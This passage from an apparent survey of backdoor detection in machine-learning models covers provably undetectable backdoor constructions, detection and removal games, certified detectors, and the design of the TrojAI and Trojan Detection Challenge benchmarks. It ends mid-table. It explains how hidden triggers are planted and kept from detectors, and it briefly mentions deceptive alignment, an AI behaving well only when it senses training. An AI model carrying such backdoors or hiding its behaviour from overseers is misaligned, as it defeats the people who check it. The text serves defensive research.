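An attacker who trains the model can do more than poison data. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a user who specifies a training algorithm and an attacker who returns a model and keeps a secret key. With the key, the attacker can slightly change any input to get the desired output. They call the backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. The attacker chooses a method first. The defender may know that method and design a detector for it, but doesn't know the key.

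Their simplest construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce one. Suppose a bank buys a model that approves or rejects loans. The attacker adds a routine to the model that treats some minor digits of each application as a possible signature of the rest. If the signature is valid, the routine overrides the model's decision. The attacker can therefore get any application approved by changing those digits, while ordinary applications practically never contain a valid signature.

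A defender with only query access would have to forge a signature to detect the backdoor. The construction works for any classifier and requires only that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. The backdoored model would return the same outputs on MNTD's ten queries as the original, so MNTD's score would not change.

A defender who can read the weights has a better chance, because Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the signature-checking routine, and the defender might recognise it. But even with the weights, the defender can't efficiently find an input on which the backdoored and original models differ. So trigger inversion would find only patches that it would also find in the original model. Seeing the attacker's backdoored inputs doesn't help the defender make new ones, because each needs its own signature.

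Fine-tuning, the usual repair, may not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network, adding one layer and keeping its size similar, so that it computes the same function but gradient descent leaves its weights unchanged. However, a defender would surely be suspicious if training didn't change the weights.

They also give constructions that withstand weight access, but only for networks with one hidden layer of random features. In one of these, the classifier is

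$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big)$$

An honest trainer draws the vectors $g_i$ and offsets $b_i$ at random and fits only the output weights $w_i$. The attacker draws them from a distribution that looks random but contains a hidden pattern. Adding the secret key to an input then shifts the argument of every cosine by about half a turn. Since $\cos(2\pi(t+\tfrac12))=-\cos(2\pi t)$, every term changes sign, and so does the model's answer. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving lattice problems on which much of post-quantum cryptography depends.

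This attacker uses the prescribed training data and algorithm, and manipulates only the random numbers. There are no poisoned examples to find, and the proof still holds if the defender has the whole training set. A user who supplied the random numbers and checked the computation could prevent the attack, but someone who downloads a finished model can't do this.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in this construction anyone can efficiently find input changes that are more effective than those the key provides, so the backdoor, though hidden, gives the attacker no power that others lack. Their own construction fixes this and covers deeper networks. It requires the first layer to be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the remaining layers to neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and the inputs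 to be whole numbers in a limited range.

The attacker chooses the first layer's matrix so that they know a vector $z$ that the matrix maps almost to zero. Adding $z$ to an input then hardly changes the output. Honestly trained networks of this type also contain such vectors, so finding one by exhaustive search would prove nothing about the trainer. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can find the vectors in those networks efficiently. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that even a detector with unlimited computing power has only a small advantage over guessing, and that this advantage shrinks as the first layer compresses more. However, the backdoor only makes the model produce similar outputs for different inputs. It doesn't force a chosen label, as a sticker on a stop sign does.

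Neither proof covers an ordinary image classifier, in which training changes all the layers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) reports a related backdoor for modern image networks and conjectures that a defender without a clean reference model can't detect it.

### A trigger that the attacker doesn't choose

Because undetectable backdoors exist, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task. The defender sees a model together with one input and must say whether that input sets off a backdoor. The game has five steps:

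1. The defender fixes a detection method, and the attacker learns what it is.
2. The attacker chooses a distribution $D$ of inputs and an honest classifier $f$ from a given class of functions.
3. Chance draws the trigger $x^*$ from $D$.
4. The attacker chooses a backdoored classifier $f^*$ from the same class. It must disagree with $f$ on $x^*$, but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs from $D$.
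5. A coin decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$. The defender also gets inputs from $D$, labelled by whichever model it received, and must say which case it is.

The trigger here is one complete input, not a sticker that works on many images. It has to be random, and the attacker must choose $f$ before seeing it. Otherwise the attacker could pick an $f$ with a single exception at $x^*$ and an $f^*$ with a single exception somewhere else. Whether given $f$ or $f^*$, the defender would receive a classifier with one exception and an unrelated input, and could only guess which classifier it was.

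With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the class. This is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way, and it measures how flexible the class is. The best guaranteed chance is

$$\max\Big(\tfrac12,\ 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\Big)$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The defence works when the backdoor changes the answer on far fewer than one in $d$ inputs.

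The defender can train a replacement classifier on the suspect model's outputs. Suppose the backdoor affects at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of ordinary inputs, with $\varepsilon$ equal to 1 in 10,000. If the defender labels 2,000 random inputs with the suspect model, the chance that the backdoor affects any of them is at most 20%. The defender trains a classifier on these examples, runs it on the input in question, and repeats the process with new samples. If most replacements classify the input differently from the suspect model, the input is probably the trigger. For a VC dimension of $d=10$, the proof limits the error to about 1.5%. For $d=1{,}000$, the bound exceeds 100%, so 2,000 examples give no guarantee. Large neural networks typically have an enormous VC dimension, so for them the theorem covers only backdoors that almost never affect an ordinary input.

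The learning method in this proof takes exponential time, but Christiano and colleagues show that any class that is efficiently learnable from labelled samples also has an efficient defence. Defence can also be easier than learning, as it is for small decision trees when all inputs are equally likely. A tree that changes its answer on very few inputs must do so at a leaf many steps from the root. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has less than a 0.1% chance of reaching a leaf 20 or more steps down. The defender can therefore check how deep the suspicious input goes, without using any samples.

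Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for general programs, represented as polynomial-size circuits. The attacker starts with a function whose answers look random, flips the answer at $x^*$, and scrambles the program so that nobody can efficiently work out how it operates. The flipped answer looks as random as the others.

Christiano and colleagues note that the defender could easily find this trigger with the original key used to build the function. The backdoor is protected here because the defender doesn't know how the model was made, whereas in the random-feature construction the defender could have the training data and still fail to detect the backdoor. They suggest studying defenders who know more about the model's origin. They are interested in deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well only when it detects signs of training,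 and in that case the developer would have the training data.

A defender in the separate-data setting could use the learning method without the attacker's data or any correct labels. But the inputs must come from $D$, the distribution that the attacker chose. Different images from the same source satisfy this condition, but images from another camera or country may not. The method also runs only when an input arrives, so it can't show that a model has no backdoor before the model is used.

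### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can sometimes mitigate a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands without first looking for germs. Its example is a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo $n$ but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$, the user picks a random number $u$, has the program compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then has it add the two results. Each attempt makes three calls, so it fails at most 45% of the time, and a majority vote over many attempts is almost always right.

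The same idea works for a model if the true labels follow a simple rule. The defender queries the model at random inputs related to the input of interest and combines the outputs. Each query looks like an ordinary input, so a backdoor that affects few inputs rarely changes an output. The paper proves this for labels that are close to a linear or polynomial function, and gives a different method for a class that includes shallow decision trees.

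The attacker in this game may choose both the model and the input, but not the true labels or the distribution of inputs. The defender needs only query access, although some methods also use correctly labelled samples, which could come from a separate clean reference set from the same distribution. The proofs don't yet cover the usual image classifiers, because nobody knows a comparably simple rule for recognising a stop sign.

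Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had earlier proposed averaging a model's answers over noisy copies of each input. This neutralises changes to the input that are small compared with the noise, and keeps the model accurate if the true labels vary smoothly. However, an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger change, and too much noise makes the model useless.

### A certificate for small, robust triggers

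*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) uses noise to detect backdoors before the model is deployed. The attacker may fully control training, but plants only one trigger with one target class. The defender has the model, knows its architecture and holds a small clean reference set. *CBD* proves that its detector flags every attack that meets a certain condition.

The defender takes one image $x_k$ from each of the $K$ classes and adds random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of strength $\sigma$ to it many times. The score is the largest average share of noisy copies that the model puts into any one class:

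$$s=\max_c\ \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Pr\big[f(x_k+\epsilon)=c\big]$$

In a clean model with four classes, most noisy copies stay in their own class and the score is close to 0.25. If the model instead has a backdoor for class 4, and half the noisy copies from each of the other three classes end up there, the score is $(0.5+0.5+0.5+1)/4=0.625$. Noisy copies move to class 4 in this way if the trigger is a small change and still works under noise, because noisy clean images then often fall among the inputs that the model treats as triggered.

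To set a threshold $s_0$, the defender trains up to 100 clean shadow models on the reference set and computes their scores. Let $\Delta$ be the size of the trigger, measured as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. Let $\pi$ be the lowest share of noisy triggered copies, over the $K$ images, that the model still puts into the target class. The detector is certain to raise an alarm if

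$$\Delta<\sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(\pi)-\Phi^{-1}(s_0)\big)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma=1$, $\pi=0.95$ and a threshold of 0.4, the guarantee covers triggers up to a size of 1.90. If the threshold rises to 0.6, it covers them only up to 1.39.

The authors tested random faint triggers with a size of at most 0.75. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the largest of these is equivalent to changing a single pixel by 0.43 in each of its three colours. The certificate covered 98% of these attacks on German traffic signs and CIFAR-10, 84% on house numbers, and 40% on TinyImageNet. Visible patches are usually too large for the certificate. On traffic signs, the detector caught 90% of the models with a BadNets patch, but the certificate covered only 15%.

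The certificate doesn't apply to attacks with several triggers or target classes. It also fails for WaNet, whose trigger is a slight warping of the image that stops working under noise. A digital signature used as a trigger is even more fragile, since changing any part of it normally makes it invalid, so the certificate doesn't contradict the proofs of undetectability. The defender can't measure $\Delta$ or $\pi$ without the trigger, so the certificate identifies the kinds of attack the detector would catch but doesn't show whether a model that passes is clean.

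### What the certificate assumes about clean models

The detection guarantee holds even if the defender's clean shadow models don't resemble the attacker's, because the shadow models only set the threshold and the condition holds for whatever threshold they produce. But a detector that always raises an alarm would also have a perfect detection guarantee, so the certificate needs a limit on false alarms, which does depend on the shadow models.

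The proof assumes that a clean shadow model is at least as likely as a clean target model to score above any given value. Xiang and colleagues argue that this generally holds because the defender trains on less data, which makes the shadow models' scores higher and more variable. Their measurements on all four datasets agree with the assumption. A small separate dataset therefore makes the assumption more plausible, but the higher scores also raise the threshold and make backdoors harder to detect.

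To compensate, the defender can discard the highest shadow scores as outliers. This lowers the threshold but weakens the limit on false alarms. With many shadow models and a nominal 5% significance level, discarding 20% of the scores raises the limit from 5% to $0.05+0.95\times0.2=24\%$. The table shows the effect for BadNets patches on CIFAR-10, with 20 backdoored and 20 clean target models trained on the full training set.

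| Defender's images | Shadow scores discarded | Backdoors detected | Covered by the certificate | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 20% | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 60% | 10% | 5% |

With fewer images, the detector flags fewer clean models but also misses more backdoors, as the theory predicts. The defender's images came from the standard test sets, so they were different examples from the same source as the attacker's. The experiments don't show whether the assumption holds when the sources differ. Shadow models trained on easier or more uniform images might score lower than clean targets, and the limit on false alarms would no longer hold. An unusual training recipe could have the same effect, much as MNTD made errors when clean targets were trained for longer.

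### More poison, more evidence

*Pick your Poison* also defines detection as a game, but measures the outcome instead of proving it. The attacker adds poisoned examples to a training set. The defender receives either the resulting model or one trained on clean data, along with independently drawn trusted examples, and must say which it received. A second game measures robustness, meaning how well the backdoor survives an attempt to repair the model.

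The paper argues that an attacker needs a backdoor that is both hard to detect and hard to repair, and that these goals conflict. On CIFAR-10, five poisoned images gave a BadNets patch an attack success rate of 69%, and the paper's detector had an AUC of only 0.56. With 20 images, the success rate was 99% and the AUC was 0.80. Repair also reduced the model's accuracy more when there were more poisoned images, by about one percentage point with 10 and nearly two with 2,000.

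The trade-off has limits even for data poisoning. Once the attack on CIFAR-10 worked almost every time, adding more poisoned images hardly made it easier to detect. The measurements also depend on the paper's own detector and repair method, and the trade-off might differ for another defender.

The trade-off is much weaker for an attacker who controls the training. The paper tests an attacker who concentrates the backdoor in a small random subset of the weights. After the attempted repair, the attack success rate was still at least 75%, while the detector's AUC was no higher than 0.66. A buyer whose seller trained the model therefore can't count on the trade-off that applies to an attacker who can only add a few images to a dataset.

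The table compares the assumptions behind these results.

| Result | Order of moves | What the attacker controls | What the defender holds | What counts as success | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pichler and colleagues | Detector, then the worst pair of distributions | Part of the training data | Model and clean samples; the proof allows even the training set | Telling poisoned from clean training in every case | Impossible unless very few different examples can exist |
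| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Backdoor method, then any efficient detector | The whole model | Query access | Telling a backdoored model from an honest one | Impossible if one-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Backdoor method, then any efficient detector | Random numbers used in training | Weights and training data | Telling a backdoored model from an honest one | Impossible under cryptographic assumptions, for one hidden layer |
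| Bogdanov and colleagues | Backdoor method, then any detector | Random numbers for the first layer | All weights | Telling a backdoored model from an honest one | Barely better than guessing, for a restricted class of deep networks |
| Christiano and colleagues | Detector, honest classifier, random trigger, backdoor | Distribution and model, but not the trigger | Model, one input, and samples labelled by the model | Recognising the trigger when it arrives | Possible for very rare changes, but not efficiently for general programs |
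| *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* | Removal method, then model and input | Model and input, but not the true labels | Query access, sometimes clean labelled samples | Accurate answers unaffected by the backdoor | Possible if the true labels follow certain simple rules |
| *CBD* | Detector, then attack | Training, one trigger and one target class | Model, its architecture and a clean reference set | An alarm before the model is in use | Guaranteed for small triggers that survive noise |
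| *Pick your Poison* | Attack, then inspection | Poisoned examples; in one test, the training | Model and trusted samples | Telling a poisoned model from a clean one | Measured trade-off, much weaker if the attacker controls training |

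## How a benchmark keeps the two sides apart

In most of the experiments described so far, the people who designed the detector also trained the backdoored models. Even if they keep the two sides' images apart, they know which triggers they used and can adjust the detector until it finds them. A benchmark avoids this by giving the two roles to different people. In TrojAI, the largest example, a test team played the attacker and contracted research teams wrote the detectors. Reese and colleagues count 19,264 models in the programme's datasets, about half of them with backdoors.

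### Sealed software and hidden models

The research teams never see the models used to score their detectors, an arrangement known as sequestered evaluation. Each team packs its detector, with all the software it needs, into a single file called a container and sends it to NIST. NIST's server copies the container to a virtual machine, cuts the machine off from the internet, and runs the detector on the hidden models. The team then gets its scores. A second server holds a few of the public models, so teams can quickly check whether their container runs.

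NIST could instead have sent the models to the teams and asked for answers. Reese and colleagues explain that researchers could then have studied each model by hand and might have worked out the hidden behaviour from its inputs and outputs. The programme's goal was to develop automatic detectors. The drawback of sealed software is that research code, which often needs its author's help to run, has to work reliably on somebody else's computer.

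Each round covers one kind of model, such as image classifiers, and most rounds have three sets of models. The training set is public and comes with labels that identify the models with backdoors. The test set is hidden and determines the public ranking. The holdout set is also hidden, and NIST uses it to check whether teams have fitted their detectors to the test set.

Teams can submit a detector about once every 12 hours. Some limit is necessary because each score reveals a little about the hidden models, and because a team that tries often enough will eventually get a good score by luck. The first round had 100 test models. Suppose that half of them had backdoors and that a team spent a month submitting 60 detectors that all guessed at random. On average, the best of the 60 would reach an AUC of about 0.63. The same detector would most likely score around 0.5 on the holdout set. A larger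 test set also reduces the effect of luck. With 288 models, as in two later rounds, the best of the 60 would reach only about 0.58.

### From cross-entropy to ROC-AUC

NIST first ranked the detectors by cross-entropy. For each model $i$, the detector reports a probability $p_i$ that the model has a backdoor. If $b_i$ is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one, the score over $n$ models is

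$$\text{CE}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[b_i\ln p_i+(1-b_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big]$$

Lower is better. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.693, and the target for the first round was half of that, 0.3465.

Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If a model is clean, a detector that reports a 0.9 probability of a backdoor adds 2.3 to the sum and one that reports 0.999 adds 6.9, although both have made the same mistake. Teams soon learned to clip their probabilities to keep them away from 0 and 1. Reese and colleagues write that teams spent a lot of time on these adjustments, even though many of their detectors already classified models correctly with a threshold of 0.5. TrojAI eventually made ROC-AUC its main measure because it depends only on how a detector ranks the models.

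AUC and cross-entropy can disagree widely. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports results for one detector on six TrojAI rounds. On agents trained to cross a randomly generated game world, the detector's AUC was 0.89, but its cross-entropy was 0.69, no better than answering 0.5 every time. The switch to AUC therefore removed the penalty for badly scaled scores, the fault that made MNTD's threshold useless when Qiu and colleagues tested it.

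Errors in the benchmark also affect AUC less than cross-entropy. NIST discovered that a software bug had left four first-round models labeled "poisoned" without a trigger, including two in the test set. A perfect detector would classify both as clean. If it gave each a 1% probability of having a backdoor, the two would add 0.09 to its average cross-entropy, about a quarter of the target, but would lower its AUC only from 1.00 to about 0.98.

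### Labelled examples of the attacker's work

TrojAI meets one condition of the separate-data setting, because teams don't build their detectors from the hidden models used for testing. It breaks another by giving teams a public training set of the same attacker's work. In the first round, each team received 1,000 labelled models made by the same people, with the same software, as the hidden ones. Teams can therefore study what this attacker did, while MNTD's defender has to guess what an attacker would do. A strict version of the separate-data setting would withhold these training models, because a buyer rarely has even one confirmed example of a particular attacker's work.

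The number of released models fell over time, though not steadily.

| Round | Training models | Test | Holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Sentiment of reviews, March 2021 | 1,656 | 504 | 504 |
| Sentiment of reviews, April 2021 | 48 | 480 | 480 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 144 | 144 |
| Malicious network traffic, March 2024 | 384 | 48 | 48 |
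| Large language models, April 2024 | 12 | 12 | – |
| Large language models, October 2024 | 11 | 136 | – |
| Survival of code, December 2024 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The first five rounds each released at least 1,000 training models. Later detection rounds released between 48 and 384, except the two with large language models, which released a dozen or fewer. One round on removing backdoors from language models came with two examples.

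Reese and colleagues say the reduction was deliberate. The organisers wanted general detectors that a team could adjust to a new kind of model with very few examples, as a real defender would have to. Cost was probably another reason in the language-model rounds, where a single model could have nine billion parameters.

A shortage of labelled models most affects the detectors that learn from them. Huster and colleagues' detector generally needs about 50 models of the same architecture. A language round in January 2022 released 210 training models, but they covered three tasks with three architectures each. That left about 23 for each combination, and many of the resulting classifiers did poorly. After NIST published the test models, Huster and colleagues added them to the training set, and the AUC on the holdout models averaged 0.77. Trigger inversion needs few labelled models or none, so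 the smaller training sets may be one reason it did comparatively well in TrojAI's later rounds.

### Checking for overfitting

The first evidence on overfitting came from the June 2020 round. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) gives holdout results for the four teams whose detectors had met the target on the test set. Two teams met the target again, with cross-entropies of 0.22 and 0.28, and two missed it, with 0.40 and 0.41. NIST concluded that the teams had not collectively overfitted the test set. That seems fair despite the two misses, which could be bad luck with only 100 holdout models.

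Reese and colleagues describe a more thorough study of the February 2021 image-classification round. The organisers ran the submitted detectors on all three sets of models and followed each team's results over time. A detector that had memorised the public models would do much better on the training set than on the hidden test and holdout sets. A team that had learned about the test set through repeated submissions would do better on it than on the holdout set.

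The study found the first pattern but not the second. The Purdue and Rutgers team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the training models and badly on both hidden sets. Its fifth did worse on the training models but better on both hidden sets, and passed the target. SRI's last submission also did worse on the training models and better on the hidden sets. Neither team scored much better on the test set than on the holdout set. The limit on submissions may have helped, but the study had no comparison group without a limit.

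The same team made the test and holdout sets in the same way, so similar scores on both may only show that a detector fits that team's habits. When the organisers tested detectors across three image-classification rounds, the Purdue and Rutgers team's early detectors carried over poorly, and so did some from other teams. The December 2020 detectors from Arm and the University of California, San Diego, did well on their own round and poorly on the ones before and after. SRI's February 2021 detectors did well on their own round but not on the two earlier ones. All three rounds involved the same task, so a change in the models and attacks was enough to make a good detector perform poorly. NIST cautions on its *Results* page that a leaderboard score applies only to the dataset behind it and doesn't measure a detector's general quality.

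### Clues that have nothing to do with the trigger

Hiding the test models doesn't help if the clean and backdoored ones differ in some way besides the backdoor. A detector can learn this difference from the training set and then score well on the hidden sets, which contain the same difference. The general remedy is to include a matched control for every backdoored model, which is a clean model trained in the same way but without the trigger and the changed labels.

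The training data are the most obvious place for a mismatch. Suppose a researcher downloads clean classifiers from a public repository and trains the backdoored ones on a smaller collection of images. A detector could then get a perfect score by recognising which collection a model was trained on. The amount of training can differ even when the original images are the same. MNTD, for example, adds poisoned copies to the originals when training its backdoored shadow models, which gives them more weight updates than the clean ones. A matched clean model would train on the same originals plus unaltered copies of the images that the attacker altered, for the same number of passes.

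Low accuracy can also reveal that a model is backdoored. In Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign experiment, the honest network had a clean accuracy of 90.0% and the backdoored one 89.3%. If a benchmark had many such networks, and their accuracy varied around these two averages with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, a detector that measured only accuracy would have an AUC of 0.84.

Reese and colleagues call accuracy and misclassification significant confounders. Many of the false alarms in TrojAI came from clean models that made mistakes. The organisers responded by requiring high accuracy from every model and training the models to resist adversarial examples. They put models that missed the requirements in a separate collection, along with surplus ones, and NIST warns that models in this collection may be poorly trained. A minimum accuracy reduces the problem but doesn't remove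 it, since both groups in the imaginary benchmark would pass a minimum of 85%. A better control is to choose clean and backdoored models with the same distribution of accuracies. Researchers can check this by calculating the AUC for detecting backdoors from accuracy alone, which should be close to 0.5.

Shared trigger lists also make detection easier by revealing the attack itself. TrojAI's organisers wrote their first trigger words and phrases for text models by hand. If a benchmark's public and hidden models both use a list of 200 phrases, a team that knows the list can insert each phrase into 20 ordinary reviews and see which one changes the model's answers. This takes 4,000 queries per model and would catch nearly every backdoor in the benchmark, but it would miss any attacker who used a phrase that isn't on the list. A benchmark can guard against this by keeping some triggers for the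 hidden models only, as Kolouri and colleagues did with their hand-drawn patterns.

Huster and colleagues report that in TrojAI's object-detection round of February 2023, the test models had different triggers from the training models and came from a different distribution. Their detector's AUC fell to 0.52, from 0.96 in the previous object-detection round. Only one method in the February round scored above 0.8. It used a form of trigger inversion and reached 0.93. The two rounds differ in other respects too, so the triggers may not account for the whole drop.

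A benchmark can also fail to separate the attacker's data from the data a user later trains on. Some attacks are meant to survive fine-tuning on clean examples. To test this, researchers have sometimes poisoned a dataset, trained a model on it, and then fine-tuned the model on the clean version of the same dataset. This is unrealistic, because a user whose model has already been trained on a set of movie reviews has little reason to train it on those reviews again. It probably also makes the attack look more durable than it is. The model already classifies most of the clean reviews correctly, so fine-tuning hardly changes its weights, and the backdoor stays in place. A better test uses a second dataset for the same task. Gu and colleagues did something similar when they retrained a network for US traffic signs on Swedish ones.

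### A detector that relies on a shared starting point

The detector of Huster and colleagues is a good example of how a benchmark's construction can affect a score. It doesn't run the model or look for a trigger. It needs labelled models with the same architecture, and works in four steps:

1. Subtract the weights of the source model from which all the others were fine-tuned, if there is one, and rescale each layer.
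2. Keep the 25 layers that best separate clean from backdoored training models.
3. Within these layers, keep the 1,000 individual weights whose values best separate the two groups.
4. Fit a logistic regression, which multiplies each of the 1,000 values by a coefficient, adds them up and turns the sum into a probability.

The third step assumes that a weight at a given position does the same job in every model. This is roughly true if all the models started as copies of one source. Suppose a certain weight is 0.500 in the source. After fine-tuning on clean data it might be 0.499, 0.501 or 0.502, and after fine-tuning on poisoned data 0.506 or 0.508. A cut-off at 0.504 separates the two groups. If every model starts from its own random weights, the neuron that does this job is in a different place in each one. The weight at the original position might be 0.31 in one model and −0.72 in the next,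 so no cut-off will separate the groups.

The control is therefore to start each model from different random weights. The table shows the detector's AUC for models made each way. For the last column, Huster and colleagues first sorted each layer's weights by size, which discards their positions.

| Models | Starting point | Weights in place | Weights sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection (TrojAI, August 2022) | shared source | 0.96 | 0.96 |
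| Question answering (TrojAI, August 2023) | shared source | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| MNIST (2022 challenge) | random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10 (2022 challenge) | random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 (2022 challenge) | random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| German traffic signs (2022 challenge) | random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Fixed game world (TrojAI, July 2023) | random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random game world (TrojAI, August 2023) | random | 0.89 | 0.87 |

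On MNIST and German traffic signs, the version that relies on positions does no better than guessing. It still works on CIFAR-100 and both game worlds, so random starting weights don't always remove the clue. The comparison also involves different tasks, so a stricter test would build the same set of models twice, once from a shared source and once from random weights.

Leaving out the subtraction is not an adequate control, because the AUC without it was still 0.90 for both object detection and question answering. Huster and colleagues point out that subtracting the same numbers from every model can't, by itself, make two groups easier to separate with a linear rule. The subtraction helps mainly in combination with the rescaling. The advantage comes from how the models were made, and a detector can benefit from it without having a copy of the source.

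Sorting the weights restores good detection on the 2022 networks, which suggests that the backdoors also leave traces that don't depend on position. But Mazeika and colleagues, who organised the challenge, made the backdoored networks by fine-tuning clean ones, so a detector might have picked up the additional training instead. Huster and colleagues' own experiment is more convincing because they trained its 400 clothing-image classifiers from scratch, with either a checkerboard or a watermark as the trigger. They trained a detector on networks with one trigger and tested it on networks with the other. The AUC was between 0.83 and 1.00 with sorted weights, and between 0.45 and 0.63 with unsorted weights.

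Whether a shared source counts as a leak depends on the defender. Someone who downloads a modified copy of a well-known public model can often get the original and compare the two. Reese and colleagues had this situation in mind for some rounds, but they found that it made detection much easier, especially for methods that analyse weights. They write that TrojAI trained models from scratch whenever possible. By the later rounds this was often impractical, and Huster and colleagues report that most rounds used a common source for each architecture. A high score in such a round is evidence that a detector works for a buyer who has the original model and dozens of labelled variants of it, but little evidence that it works on a model with no known original or variants.

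### How the 2022 challenge divided its models

The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, which also ran the contest for evasive backdoors, divided its models in a similar way but hid less from teams. Its main detection track had 3,000 networks, with 1,000 each for training, validation and testing. According to the challenge's *Tracks* page, teams could submit five sets of predictions a day for the validation networks but only five in total for the test networks, a much tighter limit than TrojAI's.

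Teams in the Trojan Detection Challenge (2022) submitted predictions instead of software. The organisers kept the test labels secret but published the networks, with download links in the challenge's *Detection Track Forum*. Participants could therefore examine the test networks directly, which TrojAI had taken care to prevent. The rules even allowed them to use statistics of the whole test set, for instance by clustering the networks, which a buyer with only one suspect model could not do.

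The rules also banned training any additional networks, so that teams with more computing power would not have an advantage. A team got 1,000 labelled examples from the attacker and could make none of its own, which is the reverse of MNTD's position. Mazeika and colleagues report that the winning team's detector was almost perfect with these examples, whereas the organisers' versions of three established detectors, including MNTD and Neural Cleanse, had AUCs between 0.63 and 0.74.

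Within days of the start of the Trojan Detection Challenge, a participant found a loophole in the validation networks, and the organisers replaced them on 25 July 2022. In *Addition to the competition rules & new validation set*, they banned features that are "clearly loopholes". One of their examples is a counter, stored in some networks, of the batches of data processed in training. If a backdoored network is made by fine-tuning a clean one and the count continues, its count will be higher, and a detector could separate the two groups without examining the weights. Resetting the counter would remove this clue. Giving the clean networks the same additional training, without the trigger, would also remove any clues that the extra training had left in the weights.

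The final round came closer to the separate-data setting, because its 1,000 networks came with no training set of their own. The Trojan Detection Challenge's *Final Round Dataset* announcement says the organisers wanted to see how well existing detectors worked after a change of distribution. But only the method of planting the backdoor was new. The triggers and target labels came from the same distribution as in the main track, for which every team already had labelled examples.

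## When a comparison between detectors is fair

TrojAI tests every detector on the same hidden sets of models, under the same rules. Most comparisons, however, come from research papers, where researchers choose the models, attacks and rival methods themselves. One method may need a thousand clean images and another the attacker's entire training set, so a method may score higher only because it had more data.

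### What 183 papers tested

Abad and colleagues recorded what each of 183 published defences needed and how its authors tested it. They say in their introduction that over 73% of the defences were evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but in their conclusion that 73% used only those two datasets. The first claim is more plausible, because they also find that most papers use three datasets. Only about 20% of papers use ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

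The survey's introduction also says that researchers almost never test defences against adaptive attackers, but by the survey's own count 58% of papers consider one (about 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences). The other two in five provide no evidence about an attacker who knows the method.

Many defences need auxiliary models, which the defender often has to train from scratch. Many also assume access to clean examples from the model's own training set. Abad and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic for downloaded models and would prefer defenders to use separate samples from the same distribution.

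Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own. The experiments follow no single threat model, because each defence comes with its own assumptions, and this makes the results hard for a buyer to use. On ImageNet-1K, only Metasift nearly eliminated the backdoors while keeping accuracy high (roughly 66% to 80%). Every other method either left the backdoor working or ruined the model. But Metasift works on the dataset before training, so a buyer with a finished model can't run it and is left with no defence that worked.

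### Three defenders from 2026

Recent papers still differ widely in what they give the defender. In *SCR*, the defender trains a model on the suspect dataset and by default also has 30 labelled clean images per class. That is 300 images for CIFAR-10 but 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. On average, the method finds over 99.5% of the poisoned examples and wrongly flags under 2% of the clean ones.

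*SCR* compares this method with eight others that also search a dataset for poisoned examples. Two of them, FLARE and SPECTRE, use no clean images, but SPECTRE receives the attacker's target class and the number of poisoned examples, which no real defender would know. This extra information makes the new method's win over SPECTRE more impressive than its win over FLARE, which had neither it nor clean images.

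Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, also let the defender train on the suspect dataset, but give it no other samples. Their method adds a small side branch to the network. The branch tends to learn the trigger, which is simpler than the classes, and the defender removes the branch after training. The trigger should no longer work on the resulting model, but the method does not determine whether the dataset contained poison.

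In *ODPure*, the defender can only query an object detector. The method cleans each image as it arrives. It distorts copies of the image in many ways, repairs them with a diffusion model (a type of image generator), and keeps the objects that the detector finds consistently across the copies. The defender needs no training data, but the method depends indirectly on the images other people used to train the diffusion model.

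A developer with a suspect dataset could choose between *SCR* and the method of Zhu and colleagues. Comparing them would be useful if the comparison included what it takes to collect the clean images. Neither method would help someone who had bought an object detector, but that person could use *ODPure* regardless of how it ranked in a table.

### What "no clean data" can mean

*Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests a new attack against seven defences and lists how much clean data each one received. The attack adds a faint checkerboard pattern to 20 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images without changing their labels. The trigger works on 95.7% of test images. The table shows the amount of clean data listed for each defence, what else the defence requires, and its results on CIFAR-10.

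| Defence | Clean data | Also requires | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
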